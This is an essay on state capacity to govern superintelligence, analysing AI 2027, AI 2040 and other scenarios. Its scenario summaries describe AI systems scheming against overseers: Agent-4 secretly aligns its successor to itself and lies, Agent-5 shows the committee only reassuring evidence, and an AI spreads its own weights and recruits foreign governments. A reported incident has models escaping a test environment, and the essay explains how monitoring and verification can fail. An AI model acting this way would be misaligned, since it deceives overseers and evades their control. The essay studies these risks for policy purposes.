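# Could governments govern superintelligence? State capacity and the assumptions behind AI scenarios

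## What would governing superintelligence require of a state?

Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Nobody has built one, but the leading AI companies say they intend to. Plans for surviving superintelligence usually rely on governments to notice the danger, restrain the companies, check that rival countries keep their agreements, and deal with emergencies. Whether governments could do all that depends partly on what the AI systems turn out to be like. It also depends on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which political scientists have long studied.

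### What might be coming, and how fast

The nearer milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, collects eight definitions of AGI, and forecast dates depend heavily on which one is used. It discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

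The threshold for superintelligence also varies. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets it well above the best individual human. Their superintelligence would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. This matters for a government because an agency is itself a group of experts. Several hundred specialists might catch the mistakes of a system that is merely better than any one of them, but a system that met the DeepMind threshold would outperform the whole agency. This gap in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees is called capability asymmetry. The gap need not be infinite, since Genewein and colleagues stress that physical and computational limits would constrain even a superintelligence.

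Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence, might last months or decades. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks. They thought a pace up to five times slower or faster was plausible, which gives a range of about ten weeks to five years.

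Much of the argument over speed is about compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems. Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends. Each year, hardware yields about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold annual rise in "effective compute". Compute appeals to regulators because inspectors can count chips and buildings, but Sarma and colleagues warn that it is a crude guide to what a system can do. It becomes a cruder guide as algorithms improve, because the same capability takes less compute. If algorithms keep improving at that rate, a legal limit on training compute would have to fall to a twenty-seventh of its starting level within three years to block the same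 capability.

As of late 2026, AI systems already beat humans at many tasks, but Genewein and colleagues do not yet think them general enough to count as AGI. Their examples of such tasks include converting a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In June, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves far more slowly than AI. He observed that models which could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies. By November, Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, gives the companies one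 to ten years to build smarter-than-human systems. Genewein and colleagues allow that progress could instead run into natural limits by the end of the decade.

### Companies, governments and the systems themselves

"Governing superintelligence" can refer to different jobs, and a state could do one well and another badly. One is governing the companies and foreign states that build the systems, which involves familiar kinds of regulation and diplomacy applied to an unfamiliar subject. Anthropic (2026), for instance, has proposed that developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to an agency with the authority to act on them.

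A government also has to govern its own use of AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that soldiers and civil servants have values and interests that differ from a president's, and that they are a significant check on executive power. An administration that replaced them with obedient AI systems would weaken that check, even if it regulated the AI industry well.

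Governing superintelligence would also require that someone be able to correct the systems' behaviour. A government could fail at this even if every developer obeyed every rule. The law can require a company to train its model to follow a list of principles and to test whether the training succeeded. But *AI 2027* describes a company whose staff, using current methods, "can't check to see whether or not it worked". Such a company could send the regulator an honest report that is wrong.

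Public ownership does not avoid this problem. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government brings AGI development under its direct control, leaving no private developer to restrain. The first priority on its list is still to keep checking whether the project is likely to find a way to control AI that is smarter than people.

Rost (2026) gives a more general reason in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Legislatures can safely delegate power to a central bank or a regulator because they can monitor it, assess its performance and take the power back. If the agent understands its overseers far better than they understand it, monitoring fails first, and the other safeguards depend on it. Rost is writing about an AI with formal public authority, a narrower case than an AI working inside a company, but monitoring seems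 about equally difficult in both.

Regulating AI companies still matters because it can prevent loss of control, meaning a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. That seems right. The state can make companies use reliable methods of control if they exist, and make companies stop if they don't. The danger arises when nobody can tell whether the methods are reliable, and both the company and the regulator have reasons to hope that they are.

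### Seven functions

In July 2026, during an in-house test of their cybersecurity skills, some of OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To deal with events like this one, or worse ones, a state would have to perform seven functions, each with its own deadline: notice, understand, decide, compel, verify, respond and sustain.

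An agency may depend on developers to learn that something has happened. In the July case, the European Union's AI Office learned from OpenAI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. Anthropic's proposal would give developers 15 days to report a serious security incident, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

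To understand the incident, the agency's own evaluators would rerun the test and work out whether the model could escape again under other conditions. They would need an answer before the company gave more people access to the model. Routine reporting may be too slow for this. Anthropic proposes a risk report at least every six months, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, it roughly triples in that time.

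Deciding means that someone with legal authority settles before the release date whether the model may be released. Officials can save time by agreeing beforehand on what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research.

The government then has to compel the company to follow its decision. It would serve an order to halt a training run and have a court ready to enforce it within days, since anyone who holds a finished model can copy it perfectly. Verification, which means checking that a company or country is keeping to agreed limits, takes longer and has to be ongoing. Inspectors might check the chips in a data centre against a register and look at what those chips are running. The time between visits would have to be shorter than a forbidden training run, or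 the run could start and finish without being seen.

Responding means acting once the other measures have failed. If a system copied itself onto rented servers in six countries, an emergency agency would have hours to reach the cloud companies and get the machines shut down, so it would need the legal power to do so beforehand. RAND's researchers on AGI report as a common finding that the tools and plans for a crisis have to exist long before it.

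Sustaining governance takes longer than the other functions. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Inspectors would have to keep their budgets and their best engineers throughout that period, which would include at least two American presidential elections.

Doing most of this well may not be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a government had a 90 percent chance of performing each function adequately, and that the chances were independent. It would perform all seven adequately about 48 percent of the time. Real failures would not be independent. A shortage of engineers, for example, would make it harder to notice, understand and verify. If the odds on each function stayed the same, this overlap would make both complete success and several simultaneous failures more likely.

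### Why a capable state may still be bad at this

Under scholarly definitions of state capacity, whether the American or the Chinese state is "competent" depends on the project or policy in question. Centeno, Kohli and Yashar, in *Unpacking States in the Developing World*, define state capacity as the organisational and bureaucratic ability to implement governing projects. *State Capacity as Power* (2016) defines it as the strength of the causal link between the policies governments adopt and the outcomes they intend, and identifies money, skilled people and information as the resources behind it.

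A government can renew millions of passports a year, each within weeks, and still take twenty years to build a railway. The passport office repeats one task using records it already holds, while the railway needs land, contractors, court rulings and the continued support of several successive parliaments. Some of the seven functions, such as logging incident reports, are more like renewing passports, and others are much more like building a railway.

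Peru and Mongolia have similar incomes per head, but during the pandemic, from 2020 to 2022, Peru had 45 percent more deaths than expected and Mongolia had 1.4 percent more. The Economics Observatory's *What is state capacity and why does it matter?* makes this comparison and concludes that there is "no single, unified capacity". It also finds that the World Bank's general score for government effectiveness accounts for about 29 percent of the variation in excess deaths between countries, compared with 15 percent for income. Because the score leaves most of the variation unexplained, a state's good general reputation is only weak evidence that it would handle an AI emergency well.

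Centeno and colleagues also distinguish capacity from performance, because politics affects whether a state uses the capacity it has. A state may be able to shut a data centre and choose not to. The distinction matters most for deciding, the function where ability and willingness are hardest to separate. It also helps avoid the circular argument of inferring capacity from good results and then using that capacity to explain them. There are no results from governing superintelligence yet, so any judgement has to rest on what agencies have now and how states have managed comparable tasks.

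### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast is a claim about how likely something is. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, which its writers use to explore or test ideas, not necessarily to predict. A plan recommends what someone should do. A document can be more than one of these, and readers then tend to criticise it as the wrong one.

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* show how easily this happens. They share several authors, and both tell a detailed story about American and Chinese AI. But Kokotajlo and colleagues said *AI 2027* aimed for predictive accuracy and recommended nothing. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. *AI 2040* mainly recommends a plan. It does not expect governments to adopt the plan, but it does predict what would follow if they did. A critic who says Washington would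 never sign such a deal is therefore not contradicting *AI 2040*, unlike one who says the deal would collapse two years after signing.

A recommendation still depends on claims about governments. A capacity assumption is a claim, stated or unstated, that some government will be able to do a particular thing by a particular time. It is load-bearing if the plan would have to change should the claim prove false. One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, thought that *AI 2040* seems to assume, without saying so, that by 2028 political leaders will have come to see AI as a race to superintelligence, inseparable from rivalry with China. Leaders who did not see it that way would have no reason to seek the deal.

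Whether such an assumption is realistic depends on which of at least three senses of "realistic" is meant. It can mean possible, likely, or "plausible enough to aim for", as the AI Futures Project describes its plan. This third sense is stronger than "possible" but much weaker than "likely". It can be a good reason to pursue a plan when the alternatives are worse, but it is a poor reason to count on that plan when making other decisions.

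The remaining sense, "in time", is the most demanding, since a state can acquire a capacity too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's proposals for regulating frontier AI, found that most of what the proposed regime needs to function has yet to be built, much of it by policymakers. A government might well manage this in ten years. But Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years, in which case much institutional preparation "may be overtaken by events entirely".

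## What do the main scenarios assume about AI systems and about governments?

Scenarios of advanced AI rest on assumptions about the systems: how fast takeoff is, how many developers lead, whether people can control the systems, and how much anyone outside the companies can see. They also rest on assumptions about the state, which writers spell out less often. A government has to be aware of what is happening, act quickly and competently, hold back when racing ahead looks attractive, and be united enough that one branch does not undo another's work.

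### What Washington knows in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows the American government almost month by month. A fictional company, OpenBrain, leads the field. Its American rivals trail by three to nine months, and China's best company, DeepCent, by about six. OpenBrain uses each of its models, numbered from Agent-1 upwards, to speed up research on the next, and keeps the best ones in-house. According to the notes to *AI 2027*, 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 officials know in January 2027 what Agent-2 can do. Only five of those officials work for the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body.

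The officials are paying attention. In February OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the institute, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. A staff memo gives the President options that go as far as nationalising the company. His advisers from the technology industry argue against that, and he settles for stricter security terms in a defence contract, which come too late to stop Chinese spies from stealing Agent-2. By August the White House has a plan to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's rivals under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. It has also asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack data centres in China. Far fewer officials plan for an AI system going rogue, which the government thinks is unlikely.

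This imagined government is competent mainly at what security agencies already do. It rushes through security clearances for OpenBrain's staff, taps their phones and eventually catches the last Chinese spy. But it can't judge for itself whether an AI system is safe. When the President asks how alignment works (how developers get a system to pursue the goals they intend), he has to rely on OpenBrain's assurance that its systems are fully obedient. According to the notes, Congress and the courts can't stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed.

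By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each of which is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly fifty times as fast. Agent-4 is secretly working to make its successor loyal to itself. Weaker models that monitor it find suspicious signs, and a few researchers write a memo. In October somebody leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress and the public learn of Agent-4 only through this leak. Months earlier, the security drive had pushed safety sympathisers out of OpenBrain for fear they would become whistleblowers. The rest of the plot depends on the leaker, who might also have been removed if the security drive had been more thorough.

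The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. The committee then must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind and the evidence against Agent-4 still circumstantial.

### One committee, two endings

*AI 2027* splits into two endings at this point. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. The model, the memo and the Chinese rival are the same in both, and the votes differ because two members change sides. Comparing the endings therefore comes close to isolating the effect of restraint, one of the assumptions about governments. The comparison is imperfect because company executives also sit on the committee, so the restraint is only partly the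 government's.

If the committee continues, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence. China's leader, frightened by his own researchers, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. The President refuses because America is winning. Senior officials come to consult Agent-5 for hours a day, and by 2028 they almost always follow its recommendations. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace that serves only themselves, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

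If the committee slows down, OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question the copies separately and catch them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker model, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 makes research about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. To make up for the lost speed, the President uses the Defense Production Act in November to transfer most of the compute of five trailing companies to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. There is still no deal with China, but by January 2028 OpenBrain has a capable model that shares the goals its developers intended. The writers meant this branch to show the most likely way for humans to stay in control from that starting point.

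Two votes can reverse the ending only because the AI system Agent-4 submits to being shut down, the researchers find a working training method in about three months, and DeepCent does not pull far ahead while they look.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops the first of these conditions. In this variant, three American companies are nearly level and the government reacts "somewhat more competently". After a model's software update kills four hospital patients, Congress makes the companies hand their models to the Department of Energy for security testing and approves $1.5 billion for AI interpretability and control. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and a rival company's model to examine each other. Experts conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President has it shut down.

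By then Agent-4, which helped run OpenBrain's cybersecurity, has already let Chinese hackers copy it. In November it spreads its own weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, across the internet. The variant changes several assumptions at once, so we can't use it to isolate the effect of any one of them. Still, its government makes the right decision, for good reasons and at considerable sacrifice, but a few weeks too late to contain the model. A scenario that assumes restraint must also assume that someone exercises it while an order can still stop the system.

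### Will governments take control, or lose it?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed a much more capable state in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay of June 2024. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and expected automated researchers to turn it into superintelligence soon afterwards. He believed no start-up could handle superintelligence, and predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would be running some form of national AGI project that drew in the leading laboratories. He considered control of superintelligence an unsolved but solvable problem, and wanted America to have a healthy lead over China so that the project would have time to be careful. His scenario therefore assumes that the government can recognise the stakes in time, persuade or compel the companies to join, protect the project from spies, and use part of its lead to work on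 safety.

A general reason to expect governments to take control of AI is that they rarely leave a technology that could decide wars in private hands. The US government monopolised nuclear technology, slowed the spread of missiles, and tried to control encryption. It also has legal tools. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests the Defense Production Act might be enough, since it lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts. Experts disagree, however, about how likely centralisation is.

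These precedents support different conclusions. The attempt to control encryption largely failed because anyone could copy the software. AI is similar in that a finished model is a file, but training the best models takes scarce chips and enormous buildings. The Manhattan Project is a weaker precedent than it looks, since the government owned it almost from the start and did not have to take it over from anyone.

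Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a leading AI project might instead become more powerful than any government. If the project can make its AI do what it wants, its board will probably have the final say over the AI's goals. If AGI then rapidly improves itself into superintelligence, the board controls a system that could automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, and disarm other powers without a fight. Unless somebody checks it quickly, the project becomes a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it. How likely this is depends on how fast AI progresses, how long that progress lasts, and how little the project needs from outsiders.

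This is compatible with Aschenbrenner's expectation that the state will absorb the project, because Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a world government. The company's own government starts with far more force and can monitor the company, and Forethought expects it to step in if the company becomes too powerful. Forethought sees more danger in a project that a government already runs, because no higher domestic authority can restrain it. Aschenbrenner's national project would be one of these. A successful takeover would therefore stop a company from becoming too powerful, but would give the same power to a state, or to the few people who direct its project. Forethought still prefers government control to company control, but favors a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes, under an arrangement that expires after some years.

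The main disagreement is about timing. "Can step in" means that officials understand what the company has while they are still more powerful than the company, and that their orders take effect. *AI 2027* gives them about nine months, from a superhuman programmer in March to superintelligence in December, and for most of that time they rely on the company for information. *AI 2027* also warns in its notes that taking compute from unwilling chief executives would be "a huge political and legal nightmare", and suggests bringing them in and buying them off. In the slowdown ending, the President does this, and the chief executives join the leadership of the merged project. So a government could take formal control while the chief executives still make many of the decisions.

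Governments seem likely to intervene if officials come to see AGI as Aschenbrenner does, but neither side has shown much evidence that they would do so in time.

### Scenarios for policymakers

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes several possible futures. British government departments use it, as they used an earlier version, to test how their policies would fare in them.

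The office made the original set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. They chose five factors that were both very important and very uncertain, and defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030. This gave 32 possible combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative.

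For the June 2026 update the office rewrote the evidence and split the effect on jobs from the spread of AI use. The six "critical uncertainties" are now capability, distribution and access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. Each has a scale from one to five, which allows 15,625 combinations in principle. The office again chose five:

- **Slow Burn:** progress slows, and security measures contain most harms.
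- **Open Frontier:** progress slows, but AI spreads widely and security measures struggle.
- **Augmented Growth:** progress continues, jobs adapt, and international standards keep systems mostly secure.
- **Transformation Economy:** progress continues, AI displaces many workers, and most of the profits go abroad.
- **Take-Off:** AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, misaligned systems pose severe risks, and competitors neglect safety.

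The office gives no probabilities. It also leaves out anything the British government might do, because a scenario that already included the government's response could not be used to compare responses. State capacity is not among the six uncertainties either.

These scenarios can help a department test whether a policy suits different circumstances, but they assume that the state can carry it out. Suppose the department wants every powerful model to pass an official safety test before release. It can ask whether the rule would work in Open Frontier, where people can download capable models from many sources, or in Take-Off, where a few foreign companies are racing and may not want to wait for British approval. It might find that the rule works only when a handful of companies need access to the British market. But it could also conclude that the rule was sound in all five scenarios even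 if it could not hire enough qualified testers in any of them.

The scenarios also make implicit assumptions about state capacity. If international standards keep AI mostly secure in Augmented Growth, then some governments or other bodies must have written good standards and got companies to follow them. A department that tests its policy against this scenario takes that success for granted. Take-Off combines the fastest progress with poor security and poor cooperation, so no scenario in the set shows what competent, cooperating governments could do about a fast takeoff. The office encourages departments to adapt the scenarios, and a user could write one that does. *AI 2040* calls for governments to slow development by agreement, and a fair test of that proposal would need such a scenario.

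*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, presents five scenarios with two endings each. They differ mainly in whether automated research leads to fast or gradual progress and whether one actor dominates or many compete. CFG lists the assumptions behind each scenario, which makes the set unusually easy to examine. The "Plateau" scenario has four, none about governments: larger models bring diminishing returns, AI agents struggle with long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly, and funding dries up.

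Yet governments matter a lot in one of Plateau's endings, "Decentralised mayhem". A company releases a powerful model that anyone can download, with safeguards against misuse. Governments decline to restrict such models because public services depend on them. In December 2027 a research group breaks the safeguards, and hackers use the uncensored versions to attack shops, transport networks and local authorities. By mid-2028 the United States, the European Union and China have all passed matching laws against publishing models above a certain size. CFG presents this as a failure, and it is one, since nobody can recall a model that is already on the internet. But the ending also assumes very capable legislatures, which pass matching laws within about six months of the safeguards being broken. The EU's AI Act took about three years to get from proposal to law, and it didn't have to match American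 or Chinese legislation.

RAND's scenarios are about power between states. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight scenarios, which combine who develops AGI (one actor or several) with four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because something halts its development. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed 26 people, and chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood. They acknowledge that most interviewees were AI experts, who may have focused more on technology than on other factors.

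Pavel and colleagues follow each scenario with the assumptions behind it, and here governments get more attention. In their most hopeful scenario, a coalition of democracies leads, Washington and its allies jointly keep advanced chips from their rivals, and policymakers work with developers to make AGI reliable. In "The Wild Frontier", export controls fail, AGI turns out to be cheap, and states lose power to companies, criminals and others. "The Corked Bottle" begins with an AI accident that frightens governments into a treaty. America and China both sign it and cheat on it, and neither can verify whether the other is cheating, but the treaty still slows them down.

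The table sets out what each work assumes. Where a work contains many scenarios, the entries give the range or a telling example.

| | *AI 2027* | *Situational Awareness* | Government Office for Science | CFG | Pavel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI: speed of takeoff** | Months | Fast | Progress slows, continues or takes off | Fast or gradual | Varies; two scenarios halt AGI |
| **AI: leading developers** | One American company, one Chinese | One American state project, racing China | Varies, but a few companies dominate | One or many | One or several |
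| **AI: controllability** | Lost in the race ending, regained in the slowdown | Hard but achievable | Weak in Take-Off | Safeguards fail in Decentralised mayhem | Good under the coalition, poor in The Wild Frontier |
| **AI: visibility to outsiders** | Low until a leak | Low, for security | Not a separate variable | High where models are open | Low in The Corked Bottle |
| **State: awareness** | White House early, Congress after the leak | Washington wakes up by 2027 or 2028 | UK response left out | Officials miss early warnings in Decentralised mayhem | An accident provides it in The Corked Bottle |
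| **State: speed** | Quick on security, slow on law | Fast | UK response left out | Laws within months, after the damage | Treaty comes before AGI spreads |
| **State: competence** | Good at catching spies, poor at judging AI | High | Assumed wherever standards work | Enforcement is inconsistent | Export controls work in one scenario, fail in another |
| **State: restraint** | Decided by a 6–4 vote | Uses its lead to be careful | Weak among competitors in Take-Off | Governments leave open models alone | Both powers cheat on the treaty |
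| **State: unity** | President and Congress at odds | High | UK response left out | Europe divided in one scenario | Allies cooperate under the coalition |

The assumptions in the first four rows differ across scenarios by design, while those in the last five differ mostly as a by-product of the plot. Only *AI 2027* deliberately changes an assumption about governments while holding the AI systems fixed, and it does so once.

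### Do only the United States and China matter?

Most of these scenarios focus on two governments. In *AI 2027*, America's allies are left uninformed for months. OpenBrain has promised to show Britain its models before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, so Britain learns nothing about the models the company keeps to itself. When European leaders find out, they hold summits and demand a pause, to no effect. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers commissioned with RAND, likewise presents the race as one between leading powers, "particularly the United States and China".

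This is a reasonable description of who is likely to train the most capable models, but a less convincing one of who could affect the outcome. *AI 2027* has American companies holding 70 percent of the world's AI compute in August 2027 and China holding 10 percent. The remaining 20 percent, twice China's share, must belong to everyone else. It is spread among many owners, so it is not a third competitor, but an agreement that ignored it would leave many chips uncounted.

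Other countries also make the chips. In the same month of the scenario, one Taiwanese company supplies more than 80 percent of America's chips. Pavel and colleagues point out that the United States does not control the semiconductor supply chain alone, so it cannot keep chips from its rivals without allied help. Their hopeful scenario therefore depends on the assumption that Japanese and South Korean export officials are competent. Forethought adds that countries that control part of the supply chain could threaten to withhold components until the leading project shared its models with them.

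Smaller powers have begun to write scenarios in which they make their own decisions. *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a workshop co-hosted in spring 2025 by Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. It warns that a country might decline economically and militarily if it adopts AI too slowly. Such governments may therefore need to adopt the same systems they would like somebody to restrain.

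The AI Futures Project's variant gives another reason to look beyond the United States and China. After Agent-4 has spread its weights online, it writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, tells them that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help them catch up. Any government with enough compute can accept. The US and Chinese governments might between them decide whether anyone builds such a system, but containing one that had escaped would depend on the governments with the least reason to trust either of them.

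## What would the AI 2040 plan need governments to do?

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, tries to deal with that distrust directly. Its main proposal, Plan A, is an agreement between the United States and China that is meant to hold even if each side expects the other to cheat. In a follow-up post, *Plan A*, lead author Larsen (2026) points out that nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal in nearly as much depth. That detail makes *AI 2040* a good test case, since most proposals are too vague to show which officials would have to do what, or by when.

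In the scenario, Congress passes a weak transparency law in 2027 and AI becomes the biggest issue of the 2028 election. In 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, the president proposes a deal and China accepts. The two governments then have five main jobs, and each draws on several of the seven functions.

| Step | When | What governments do | Main functions |
|---|---|---|---|
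| The deal | 2029 | Agree to slow down, and halt all new training runs | Notice, decide, compel |
| Declared and monitored data centres | From 2029 | Find nearly all the world's AI chips and check what they run | Compel, verify |
| Open research | From 2030 | Make companies publish how they train their models, and act on what outsiders find | Notice, understand, compel |
| Limits on capability | 2030 to 2040 | Agree on what is unsafe, ban it everywhere, and pause at the level of top human experts | Understand, decide, sustain |
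| Mutual vulnerability | By 2034 | Put new data centres where the rival can destroy them | Respond, sustain |

*AI 2040* argues that China would accept a deal, but it assumes that the US government would notice the danger and decide to offer one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave believably.

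### Finding the chips

The plan's first-year accounting of compute is deliberately crude. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a detailed guide to the scenario and its supplements, gives the thresholds. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare their holdings first. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that forecasters use as a unit of compute.) Within a year, the governments have accounted for the holdings of every company that owns more than 0.001 percent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Chip factories also declare their sales, so analysts can compare what the sellers shipped with what the buyers received.

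About 1 percent of chip sales cannot be traced, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners scrapped the chips. Satellite images reveal data centres holding half of the missing compute. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward. By the end of 2029, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent.

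Commentators quote several versions of this number, which measure different things. Alexander gives 98.5 percent as the share of existing chips that the two countries could track down. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, gives about 99 percent as the share of AI compute in data centres big enough to declare. The scenario's 1 percent is a limit on how much each side believes the other is hiding. A deal depends most on this last number, which is also the hardest for a government to establish because it concerns chips that inspectors haven't found.

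Even 1 percent is a lot of compute. If 2,800 H100-equivalents make up 0.001 percent of the total, then 1 percent is 2.8 million, worth about $18 billion at the scenario's prices. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project calculates that a country hiding 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to turn it into a decisive advantage. Larsen's figures allow a rough check. His best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute makes takeoff six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut slowed it by the same factor, an effort with a hundredth of the compute would need between 12 and 64 years for a takeoff that would otherwise last one year. Plan A lasts eleven years, so at the low end of that range it would end only about a year before the hidden effort completed its takeoff.

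Finding chips mostly requires auditors, customs records and satellites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a technical report, finds that foreign inspectors could start immediately with the simplest approach, visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure nobody moves them. The inspectors would need permission to enter, which both governments give in the scenario.

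### Checking what the chips are doing

During the 2029 pause, companies may keep running their existing models but may not train new ones. Inspectors can't tell which a chip is doing from its location alone, so each country fits the other's data centres with devices that can distinguish training from running a model.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how this could work. A tap on the data centre's network captures what passes between the machines. The operator commits to a record of the work before learning which parts the inspectors will check, so it can't alter the record afterwards. The inspectors then rerun a random selection of the recorded computations on isolated machines, and if the results don't match, the record is false.

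With random checks, this takes little work. If an operator falsified 1 percent of the entries, inspectors who reran 300 chosen at random would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false entry, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. Inspectors can't use this method to catch work on chips they haven't found, so they have to search for chips first.

Alexander thinks the technology would take one or two years to build. But according to Dave Friedman's critical essay, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the project's own assessment is that many essential systems don't exist, and that core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring either hasn't started or is not on track. Both could be right if Alexander is describing how long the work would take and the project is describing how little of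 it anyone is doing. Amodo, an engineering firm with a commercial interest in the subject, indicates the scale of the work so far in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips, and another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack its devices and publish the results.

Money is probably not the main obstacle. Kokotajlo expects the first hardware to cost less than $10 billion in total and to add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. A delay would not necessarily ruin the plan either. In the scenario, training resumes in January 2030, but Larsen notes that the two countries could stay paused until they trusted their safeguards. He considers it more important that they can eventually agree on whether anyone could steal the models. A longer pause would ease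 the pressure on engineers, but politicians would have to keep the world's most valuable companies from training new models for as long as the engineers needed.

### Open research and a shared speed limit

When training resumes, companies have to publish almost everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations are supposed to stay private. Each country regulates its own companies, without a world regulator, and everyone else can see how well it does so.

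This part of the plan relies least on a government's own experts. In *AI 2027*, Congress learned about a dangerous model only because somebody leaked a memo. Under Plan A, rival companies, universities and foreign governments could read how a company trained its model and raise the alarm. A government would still need officials who could judge which alarms were justified and had the authority to act on them.

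Openness also helps cheats, because a secret project could use the published research and nobody can withdraw an idea once it is out. The countries in the scenario therefore steer companies towards progress through bigger training runs rather than better algorithms, since they can switch off a data centre. To do this, regulators would have to distinguish harmless research from discoveries that make training much cheaper, preferably before publication.

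One reader responded to the AI Futures Project's announcement by calling for the opposite policy, in which only researchers with security clearance would see advanced work and American and Chinese officials would be present in each other's laboratories. The project replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though it was open to stricter rules given enough political will. Another participant objected on practical grounds that if only the two governments knew about a very efficient algorithm, either could run it in secret. Secrecy would therefore reduce the number of parties able to cheat, but the two governments left would be the best able to hide it.

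From 2030 to 2035, companies gradually build AI up to the level of top human experts, and then everyone stops making it more capable. Huge numbers of these systems spend the next few years doing alignment research, under guard and monitoring one another. The careful approach to superintelligence resumes in 2040. Regulators decide what to allow based on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to build or use.

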